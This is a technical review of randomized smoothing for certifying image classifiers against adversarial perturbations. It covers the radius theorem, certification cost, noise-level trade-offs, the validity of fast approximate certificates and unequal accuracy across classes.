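# Costs and Weaknesses of Randomized Smoothing: Spoofed Certificates, Lost Accuracy and Unequal Classes

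## How a smoothed classifier predicts and certifies

Randomized smoothing is a method for building image classifiers whose answers provably survive small changes to the image. It defends against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but that a neural network labels wrongly. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) that ordinary classifiers often score close to 0% against such an attacker, even when the permitted change is tiny. Many defences have been training methods that stopped the attacks known at the time but failed against stronger ones, and *Position* (2025), a critique of research on such attacks, still describes progress on the problem as slow. Randomized smoothing is one of a smaller group of defences that come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified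 Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, when no other guaranteed defence could handle full-size ImageNet pictures.

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, which is usually a neural network. When random Gaussian noise is added to every pixel value of an image x, the base classifier's label may change from one draw of the noise to the next. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often over all possible draws. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a noisy copy of x. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

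At σ = 0.5 the noise is plainly visible and far larger than any change the method guards against. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the large random disturbance as drowning out the small malicious one.

### The radius theorem

Distance here means ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values. In its two-class form, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues runs as follows. If p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

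R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to z. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. A vote share of just over 50% therefore gives a radius close to 0, a share of 84% gives about σ, and a share of 97.7% gives about 2σ.

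With more than two classes, the full formula also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up label: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Nearly everyone replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, the largest value it could have, which gives the two-class formula again. This never increases the radius and usually shrinks it only a little, because the votes that don't go to the winner tend to go to a single runner-up.

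This formula holds for any base classifier, even a neural network that nobody understands. Suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian cloud centred on x + δ instead of x, and the smoothed classifier keeps its label if the base classifier still assigns that label to more than half of the new cloud. Nobody can measure that share for a large network at every possible δ, so the proof considers all base classifiers that would produce the observed p_A at x and finds the one that does worst after the move.

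*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives the intuition. The worst base classifier assigns the winning label where noise around the original image is likely to land and noise around the altered image is not. It can be built by ranking all points by the ratio of the two densities, altered over original, and assigning the winning label from the lowest ratio upwards until the total probability under the original density reaches p_A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that this construction is optimal. For two Gaussians with the same spread, the ratio depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ, so the worst base classifier is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and the winning label on the side with the lower ratios.

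The rest is arithmetic along a single line. For the linear classifier to win a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. Moving the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by a distance ‖δ‖ leaves the winning label with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This share falls to exactly one half when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius in the theorem. The number of pixels does not affect the calculation, because only the noise along the direction of δ matters.

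The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier's design or training. For any change to the input longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p_A whose smoothed label flips. Certifying a larger radius with the same noise therefore requires more information about the network than its vote share at x.

### Certifying and predicting

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification relies on sampling. The procedure first classifies a small sample of noisy copies, typically 100, and takes the most common label as the candidate. It then classifies a fresh, much larger sample of n copies, typically 100,000, and counts the votes for that candidate. From this count it calculates a lower confidence bound on p_A, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α. If the bound is above one half, the procedure substitutes it for p_A in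 the theorem and returns the label with a certified radius. Otherwise, it abstains.

The procedure chooses the label with one sample and tests it on another, because a label chosen for doing well in a sample will look better in that sample than it really is. Choosing the wrong label from the small sample does little harm, since that label will usually fail to win half of the large sample and the procedure will abstain. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes this two-stage scheme as typical, with n between 10,000 and 100,000.

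The usual bound is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Given k votes out of n, it is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or more votes is exactly α. Software computes it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. Common library functions return two-sided intervals, so the code of Cohen and colleagues passes in 2α to get the one-sided bound at α. Voráček explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) that the bound is slightly too cautious because a vote count can take only n + 1 values, so the error rate cannot equal α for every p. Voráček adds a random tie-breaking step that brings the error rate to exactly α and increases the radius, mostly for inputs on which almost all votes agree.

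Take σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and suppose that 99,000 of the votes go to the candidate. The raw share is 0.99, but the lower bound is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, and half of that gives a certified radius of about 1.14. Other counts, with the same settings, give these results:

| Votes for the candidate | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.14 |
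| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 50,300 | 0.498 | none (abstention) |

A distance of 1.14 is small but not trivial. Spread evenly over 1,000 pixel values, it allows each to change by about 9 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Raising σ reduces accuracy, and raising n increases computing time.

A user who needs a label but no radius can run a prediction procedure that takes less compute. It draws one sample, often of just 100 noisy copies, and compares the votes for the top two labels. If a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split, the procedure abstains; otherwise it returns the winner. With 100 votes shared between two labels and α = 0.001, the winner must get at least 67 votes for the procedure to return it. The procedure returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's true one with probability at most α.

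On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues found that prediction abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies fell on images that the smoothed classifier labels wrongly anyway, so abstention loses few correct predictions on ordinary images. An attacker can make the procedure abstain on an image it would otherwise label correctly by altering the image until the vote is almost tied. The smoothed classifier's label has not changed, so the theorem still holds, but the procedure will keep abstaining.

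### Clean and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least that size. An abstention counts as a failure. For a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 57% and certified accuracies of 46% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 29% at radius 1.5.

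Published certified accuracies are estimates, since each certificate has a small chance of being false. Correcting for this makes a negligible difference when that chance is capped at α = 0.001. Cohen and colleagues computed a rigorous lower bound on certified accuracy from 500 ImageNet images, and its curve nearly matched the uncorrected one.

Certified accuracy differs from the share of images that receive a certificate, because it counts only images that are also classified correctly. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports an ImageNet test in which randomized smoothing certified 70% of images at radius 0.14, but its certified accuracy at that radius was only 56%.

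### Training the base classifier on noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certified radius is small when the vote among noisy copies is close, and ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly. This is partly because the noise moves an image so far. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a list of about 150,000 numbers. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to each number moves the picture a total distance of roughly 190, while the certified radius is about 1. Practically every noisy copy therefore lies far from x, in a region that contains no natural photographs. A network trained only on clean pictures had no training examples from that region, so there is no particular reason to expect it to label noisy copies well.

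Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured the failure in *Denoised Smoothing*. A standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, smoothed without any special training, had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5, compared with 52% for the same architecture trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a network smoothed without special training had a clean accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing.

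The standard remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and keep its correct label, so that the network learns to recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that minimising the usual training loss on noisy images approximately maximises the log-probability that the base classifier labels noisy copies correctly. The noise level in training should match the level used for smoothing. In their experiment with smoothing at σ = 0.5, training at a different level lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

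People who cannot retrain the network, for instance because they can use it only through a paid online service, can instead put a denoiser in front of it. Salman and colleagues did this with a second network that removes Gaussian noise, and treated the pair as the base classifier. This raised the 4% to 33% when they had full access to the classifier and to 31% when they could only query it. Carlini and colleagues later used an off-the-shelf diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, as the denoiser. They reached 71% on ImageNet at the same radius without any retraining, though with larger and more modern networks.

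### What a certificate asserts

A certificate with radius R is a claim that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within ℓ2 distance R of the submitted input. The procedure is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − α over the random sampling, either to abstain or to issue a true claim.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, meaning the ideal vote over all possible noise. The base classifier on its own may still be easy to fool at x. The certificate also applies to the input that arrived, which an attacker may already have altered. If the altered image lies within R of the original, the smoothed classifier gives both the same label, but the certificate does not show that this label is correct.

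The probability in the guarantee describes the procedure before the noise is drawn. Voráček points out that confidence intervals guarantee nothing about an individual estimate once it has been made. Over 10,000 runs with α = 0.001, we should expect at most about ten false certificates, but the rate per certificate issued can be higher than the rate per run. For example, if the candidate label's true share of the votes on an input is just under half, the procedure will abstain at least 999 times in 1,000, and every certificate it does issue for that label will be false.

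An input without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe certificates as sound but not complete for this reason. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed label is the same everywhere, so no change to the input could alter it, yet the theorem certifies only a radius arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem allows for a worst case that real networks seldom match.

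Finally, the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and independent votes, but computer arithmetic is only approximate. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base classifier that uses rounding errors to detect which input the noise was added to. Standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around one of its inputs, although the label changed at a distance of about 0.8. They used the same trick to build a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, all of which had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest vendor would have to build such a contrived classifier on purpose. For the ordinary image classifiers that Voráček and Hein tested, their corrected sampling method produced nearly the same certificates as the standard one at essentially the same speed, so there is little reason not to use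 it.

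## Choosing the noise level and the number of samples: lost accuracy and computing time

Anyone setting up a smoothed classifier must choose the noise level σ and the sample count n in advance. The noise level mainly affects accuracy and the sample count mainly affects computing time, but together they limit the radius that any certificate can reach.

Suppose that the base classifier gives all n noisy copies the same label. This is the best possible result, but it does not prove that p_A equals 1, since a label with p_A slightly below 1 would often win every vote too. A label with probability p wins n votes in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), so the largest radius that the procedure can certify is

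σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this ceiling is about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues point out that it shows up in every plot of certified accuracy: the curve declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops straight to zero. For α = 0.001 the ceilings are:

| Sample count n | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
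| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Doubling σ doubles the ceiling on the certified radius, while going from 100,000 samples to a million raises it by only 14%. Certifying a radius of 1.0 with a unanimous vote takes about 218,000 samples at σ = 0.25, 301 at σ = 0.5 and 40 at σ = 1.0.

Most votes are not unanimous, and in those cases the certified radius depends more on the share of the vote than on the number of samples. A radius of 1.0 requires a p_A of 0.99997 at σ = 0.25, 0.977 at σ = 0.5 and 0.841 at σ = 1.0. If the base classifier mislabels one noisy copy in a thousand, the radius at σ = 0.25 cannot exceed 0.77, however many samples are drawn. Extra samples soon add little. With 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.99 for 1,000 samples, 1.11 for 10,000, 1.14 for 100,000 and 1.16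 for infinitely many. Tightening α from 0.001 to 0.0001 only slightly lowers the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, from 3.81σ to 3.74σ.

### Why more noise costs accuracy

In the ImageNet tests of Cohen and colleagues, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. The best choice depends on the radius the user needs. Certified accuracy was highest with σ = 0.25 at radius 0.5 (49%), with σ = 0.5 at radius 1.0 (37%) and with σ = 1.0 at radius 3.0 (12%). Half the required radius is therefore a sensible first guess for σ. Their summary table also lists 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, but this must be an error, presumably for σ = 1.0, because the largest radius that could be certified at σ = 0.5 in these tests was 1.91.

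Accuracy falls partly because noise hides the details that distinguish one class from another. This affects small images more than large ones. Cohen and colleagues show the same photograph at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, both with σ = 0.5, and the larger version remains much easier to recognise. Larger images may therefore allow a higher noise level.

In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) propose that training on noisy copies of images also reduces accuracy. This training spreads each image's label over a cloud of surrounding points. In their simplified model, the classifier gives each point the label whose clouds have the highest combined density there. When σ is small, almost no other cloud reaches a given training image, so the classifier can reproduce any assignment of labels to the training images. They prove that some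 assignments become impossible above a critical noise level. For example, if an image has a different label from all its neighbours, their clouds can outweigh its own.

To test this, Gao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with random labels. Without noise, the networks memorised every training label. As the noise level rose, their accuracy on the training images fell steadily, while accuracy on test images stayed at 10%, the rate expected from guessing. Clean accuracy also fell as σ rose when the networks were trained with correct labels, on MNIST and three other collections. Accuracy under attack rose at first, then fell once σ was too high.

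The theorem shows that training with noise rules out some assignments of labels, but the correct assignment may not be one of them. A rough calculation suggests that this limit matters little at ordinary noise levels. If 50,000 training images all lay at distance D from one another, the critical level for Gaussian noise would be about D/4.6. Two random CIFAR-10 images are typically 15 or more apart, which puts the critical level above 3. Some pairs are much closer, but they tend to share a label, so little accuracy is lost when the classifier cannot separate them. The detail that noise hides and the difficulty of learning from noisy images probably explain more of the drop from 67% to 44%. Some classes also lose more accuracy than others, which an average over all images conceals.

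### What certification costs in time

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 samples on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture. At 110 seconds each, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 64 days, and the team certified only 500 of them.

Predicting a class without a radius takes far less computing time. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. With so few copies the classifier abstains more often, and reducing abstentions to 1% of images took 10,000 copies. A system that needs radii for only a few inputs can predict a class for every input and certify only those few.

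Certification is still slow on faster hardware, because networks have grown as well. Lin and colleagues needed 123.5 seconds per ImageNet picture on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, with a vision transformer, a newer and larger type of network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, even a compact network took 691 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture.

Most of this computing time goes into producing the guarantee, and comparatively little of it improves resistance to attack. When Gao and colleagues attacked noise-trained networks directly, without any vote, the networks held up about as well as the smoothed versions at low noise levels. However, surviving one attack doesn't prove that a network would survive a stronger one.

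### Denoisers in front of the classifier

Putting a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier, as Carlini and colleagues did, can recover accuracy. Diffusion models suit this task because they are already trained to remove Gaussian noise. Each input keeps its guarantee because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested this design on ImageNet with 10,000 samples per image. Clean accuracy was 74% at σ = 0.5 and 56% at σ = 1.0, compared with 57% and 44% in 2019. On CIFAR-10 it was 87% at σ = 0.25, 73% at σ = 0.5 and 48% at σ = 1.0. Accuracy still fell sharply as noise increased, but from a higher starting point.

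Denoising accounts for only part of the gain. The ImageNet system combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier, and every noisy copy must pass through both. On CIFAR-10, certification with 10,000 samples took 14 seconds on an RTX 4090, or about 1.4 milliseconds per copy. The 2019 system needed 0.15 milliseconds per copy on an older card.

The results also seem sensitive to the set-up. In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues paired a diffusion denoiser with the same family of classifier, again at σ = 0.5 with 10,000 samples. They certified only 59% of ImageNet pictures with the correct label at any radius, 15 percentage points fewer than Sun and colleagues. One known difficulty is that denoised pictures differ from the clean ones the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this by training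 on the cases where the mismatch does the most harm, and achieves higher certified accuracy than earlier diffusion-based systems.

### Noise levels that vary by input

A single σ for all inputs is a compromise. An image close to the boundary between two classes needs little noise to keep the vote correct, while an image far from any boundary could tolerate more noise and get a larger radius. Several groups therefore chose the best σ for each image and then applied the usual formula, but Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that their certificates were invalid.

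The radius theorem assumes that the noise added to the original image and to the altered image has the same standard deviation σ. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who alters the image also changes σ. Even a slight change matters in high dimensions, because the length of a noise vector is almost exactly σ times the square root of the number of pixel values. A worst-case base classifier can therefore tell two noise levels apart by length alone and answer differently for each.

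Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much the noise level σ can vary before the proof fails. For a CIFAR-10 picture with p_A = 0.999, no certificate can cover a point where σ is less than 95.3% of its value at the picture. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. These limits apply to a radius near zero, and larger radii require σ to be even closer to constant.

They then built a valid method within these limits. It raises σ by about 1% per unit of distance for images far from their nearest neighbours in the training set. This made the drop in certified accuracy at the ceiling less sudden, but did not significantly change clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a base σ of 0.25, clean accuracy was 78.0%, against 79.2% with constant noise. They could not run the method on ImageNet because of numerical problems.

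Sun and colleagues avoid the limit by choosing σ from a few fixed values and keeping it constant around each input. One smoothed classifier selects σ for the image, and its certificate guarantees that the selection stays the same within some radius. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using that σ. σ cannot change within the smaller of the two radii, so the ordinary theorem applies there. Each stage has a failure probability of α/2, so the guarantee for each input still holds with a total failure probability of α.

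Certification on CIFAR-10 takes 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1. Sun and colleagues report better results than an earlier method with varying noise at most radii, but the comparison with constant noise is less flattering. These are their ImageNet figures, in per cent:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for all inputs | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
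| σ = 1.0 for all inputs | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 or 1.0, chosen per input | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At every radius in the table, one of the two constant noise levels beats the adaptive method, even though the adaptive method's classifier had extra training. The adaptive method's advantage is that one system covers the whole range of radii. A user who knows which radius matters is better off with a constant σ suited to it.

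### Certifying with fewer samples

Methods that cut the cost of sampling differ in whether they keep the guarantee for each input. Lin and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with the following results:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | Seconds per image | Guarantee for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 63.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 | yes |
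| Input-specific sampling | 61.2% | 20.0% | 6.6 | yes |
| Confidence sequences | 63.6% | 22.0% | 1.2 | yes |
| Accelerated Smoothing | 66.4% | 30.4% | 0.4 | no |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 75.2% | 0.7 | no |

**Adaptive sample counts.** The usual confidence bound holds only if n is fixed before the votes are collected. Someone who keeps sampling until the bound is good enough will issue false certificates too often. One solution is to use a small pilot sample to set n for each input and then draw a fresh sample of that size. Another is the confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α, however long sampling continues. Voráček adapted it to randomized smoothing. Sampling can therefore stop once the votes determine whether the input reaches a chosen radius. In the comparison, this was eight times faster than standard sampling on CIFAR-10 and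 five times faster on ImageNet, with practically the same accuracy. It is the clear first choice among the methods here for anyone who needs a real certificate.

**Learned estimators.** Accelerated Smoothing, a method from 2024, trains a second network to predict the vote counts, so certification needs no sampling. Preparing its training data took 180 to 190 hours. The predicted counts have no confidence bound, so the network can overstate the radius, and the table suggests that it does. Sampling 100,000 copies measures p_A almost exactly, so an estimator of the same votes should not find many more images that reach radius 1.0. Accelerated Smoothing reports 30.4%, compared with 21.8% from sampling. Unless the underlying networks differed, the radii of most of the additional images are too large.

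**Laplace-Bridged Smoothing.** Lin and colleagues propose this method and describe its certificates as formally valid. It runs the network once on the clean image and computes how the network's internal features would respond to a very small change. It treats this response as linear to work out how Gaussian noise would spread the output scores. It then replaces the resulting distribution with a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, which is more convenient, and draws 100,000 samples from it. The share of samples in which the leading class comes first replaces the vote share, and a Clopper–Pearson bound on that share goes into the radius formula.

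That bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between the linear approximation and the real network. The approximation is accurate for small changes, but at σ = 0.5 the noise moves a CIFAR-10 picture a distance of about 28. The accompanying theorem also leaves out the linear approximation's error, because it compares the Dirichlet distribution with the output of the linearized model.

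The error can be large in experiments. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real sampling gave a clean accuracy of 8.4%, which is no better than guessing. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 85.4% for networks trained the same way, and claimed a certified radius of at least 1.0 for 75.2% of images. The two accuracies cannot both describe the same smoothed classifier, and the 8.4% comes from actual votes. The method is much faster, cutting the time on a Raspberry Pi from 691 seconds to 1.4, but its output is an estimate about a simplified model and should not be called a certificate.

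**Proxy certificates.** Zargarbashi and colleagues openly replace the per-input guarantee with a weaker one. Their proxy adds noise to the image once, runs the network on it and approves the image if the network's confidence in the label exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certification on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images and choose a value at which the proxy rarely approves an image that failed certification. On average over future inputs and the choice of calibration images, at most 5% of inputs will be cases where an attack has changed the label and the proxy still approves the image. The risk can be higher for a particular image or a rare class. The guarantee also requires that future inputs, before any attack, resemble the calibration images.

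On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the approval step takes 1 pass through the network instead of 1,950. Choosing the label takes another 50 passes, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51, but the share of images approved drops from 70% to 56%. A second mode runs the full certification whenever the proxy does not approve an image. This mode approves 72% of images but is only 2.4 times faster than standard smoothing, and its guarantee still holds only on average.

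The saving is mostly limited to small radii. To allow for attacks, the method must calibrate to an error rate stricter than 5%, which for radius r is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). At σ = 0.5, this rate is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. A calibration set of 500 images is too small to establish a rate of 0.08%, which would take at least 1,200. The basic version therefore approves 29% of images at radius 0.5, where standard smoothing certifies 55%, and has no results at 0.75. A variant that takes many samples during calibration does reach 0.75, but with a vision transformer it approved 39% of images there, compared with 60% for the full certificate.

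## Checking accuracy class by class

A smoothed classifier can almost stop recognising one class without much change in its overall accuracy. If a class makes up a tenth of the test images, its accuracy can fall from 90% to 20% while overall accuracy drops by only 7 percentage points.

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They trained networks on noisy images and smoothed each one at the noise level used to train it. The first row below is for a network with neither noise training nor smoothing.

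| σ | Worst class | Best class | Class gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78% | 96% | 18 |
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 39.8 |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst classes exists before any smoothing, but at σ = 1.00 it is almost three times as large. It narrows by σ = 3.00 only because accuracy on the best class has fallen too. Cats had the lowest accuracy at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00. Automobiles had the highest at σ = 0.12, and ships had the highest at σ = 1.00.

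Smoothing a network trained without noise does far more damage. At σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes scored 0%, while one scored 72%. At σ = 0.5, the best class scored 98%, and at least eight again scored 0%. Such a network gives nearly every noisy picture the same label, so the class with that label scores high. On ImageNet, the median class's accuracy fell from 78% to 10% at σ = 0.25 and to 0% at σ = 0.5.

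### How smoothing shrinks decision regions

Mohapatra and colleagues trace the gap to the shape of decision regions. A decision region is the set of inputs to which a classifier gives the same label. Suppose the base classifier gives label A inside a ball and label B everywhere else. If the ball's surface were flat around a point on it, half of the point's noisy copies would land on each side. Because the surface curves, less than half land inside the ball, and the smoothed classifier returns B. Class A therefore loses the outer layer of its region at any noise level. Any region that bulges outwards loses inputs to the surrounding class in the same way.

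With many dimensions, class A can lose everything. Its best point is the centre of the ball. The noise has a length close to σ√d in d dimensions, so the noisy copies of the centre lie in a thin shell at that distance. If the ball's radius R is smaller than σ√d, most of them fall outside. The exact share that lands inside is

P(χ²_d ≤ R²/σ²),

where χ²_d is the sum of the squares of d independent standard Gaussian draws. The smoothed region vanishes once this share drops below one half, which happens near σ = R/√d. For R = 1 and d = 50, Mohapatra and colleagues compute a vanishing point of 0.141. Their theorem offers a simpler but looser bound, R√(2/d), which is 0.2 here. Above that level the region has certainly vanished.

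Smoothing never eliminates a cone-shaped region, because the region extends forever in one direction, but its tip recedes. A cone looks the same at every magnification, so doubling σ doubles how far the tip recedes. For a given σ, the tip recedes farther when the cone is narrower or there are more dimensions.

Certificates are also less informative in narrow regions. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated the largest radius that any choice of σ could certify for a point on the axis of a cone in 25 dimensions. This radius was 84% of the distance to the base classifier's boundary when the cone's sides were 80° from its axis, but at most 49% when they were 10° from it. Raising σ past the best level reduces the certified radius, eventually to zero.

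### Whether real networks have such regions

The argument depends on regions being bounded or narrow. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that pixel values have a limited range, so all training images fit inside a ball. They conclude that if a class's region lies inside that ball, no point in the region can be certified once σ reaches 0.708.

Their own measurements show that noise-trained networks do not meet this condition. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 pixel values, so a ball of radius 28 contains every possible picture. At σ = 1.00, noise moves a picture by about 55. A class confined to the ball would receive almost no votes for any input, and its accuracy would be zero. But even the worst class had 20.8% accuracy, so the regions of all ten classes must extend far outside the ball.

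The experiments confirm that the class gap widens as σ rises to 1.00. They do not show that the cat class loses accuracy because its decision region is compact, since nobody measured the region's shape. Another explanation is that cats resemble dogs and other animals, and noise hides the details that tell them apart.

Cats are also a weak class in networks without randomized smoothing. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored the robustness of each class in 17 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained by other methods to resist attacks. Cats came last in 76% of the networks, and automobiles came first in 10 of the 17. The scores are useful only for ranking, because they depend on an adjustable scaling factor that has no effect on the network's labels. Still, the ranking suggests that some classes are harder to make robust, and that smoothing widens an existing difference.

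### Why noise training is only a partial cure

Training on noisy images spreads each class's label outwards, which counteracts the shrinking. At σ = 0.25, the worst class scores 55% with noise training and 0% without it. But the two effects don't cancel exactly, because training penalises the network for errors on single noisy copies, while the smoothed classifier only needs to get the vote right. Mohapatra and colleagues also argue that noise training expands compact classes more than spread-out ones, so at high noise levels a compact class can take over its neighbours.

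They prove that this can happen in an example with three clusters on a line. One class forms a single cluster. Most of the other class lies in a nearby cluster on one side, and its few remaining points lie far away on the other side. With enough noise in training, even an ideal learner assigns the nearby cluster to the first class and classifies only the distant points of the second class correctly.

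When the clusters span a total length of 1, the takeover occurs at σ of about 0.7. Mohapatra and colleagues note that practitioners use noise levels this high, but the effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the distance between clusters. CIFAR-10 pictures are typically 15 or more apart, so the equivalent noise level would be above 10. The example proves that noise training can create a class gap, but it provides little evidence about whether this happens at ordinary noise levels.

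Mohapatra and colleagues also tried using more noisy copies of each image at every training step, which estimates the training loss more accurately. The accuracy of the best class changed by 9 points at most. The accuracy of the worst class, in per cent, varied more:

| σ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67 | 76 | 78 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 68 | 65 | 48 |
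| 0.50 | 46 | 51 | 52 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 22 | 28 | 27 | 3 |

Ten copies helped the worst class at every noise level, and 25 copies did about as well as ten. But going from 25 copies to 50 took the worst class from 52% to 0% at σ = 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise training, but a failure in the optimisation seems more likely. The extra copies only make the estimate of the same training loss a little more accurate, which should not cause such a large drop. The paper reports no spread across repeated runs for this trial, so the result is weak evidence either way.

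### Certified accuracy of the worst class

The gap is wider in relative terms for certified accuracy, because a class with close votes gets small radii even when its labels are right. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5. One had ordinary noise training. The other had SmoothAdv training, which adds adversarial examples to the noisy images. Certified accuracies are in per cent:

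| Radius | Noise training: overall | Worst class | SmoothAdv: overall | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4 | 36 | 59.6 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 26 | 54.0 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 14 | 45.4 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 23.4 | 2 | 31.0 | 2 |

SmoothAdv raised overall certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by almost 8 points but did not improve accuracy on the worst class. These figures are rough because Jin and colleagues used only 50 test images per class. A score of 14% is 7 images out of 50, which is consistent with a true value anywhere from 6% to 27%. Picking the lowest of ten such estimates also tends to make the worst class look worse than it is.

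Jin and colleagues then tried to help the worst class by briefly retraining the networks. They started from a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. Each column adds up to one class's error rate, so the largest total belongs to the worst class. The retraining penalises the table's largest eigenvalue, which tends to rise and fall with that total. In simulations the two were nearly equal, but the simulated tables were random, so their columns had similar totals. The match is looser in the case that matters, when one class does much worse than the rest.

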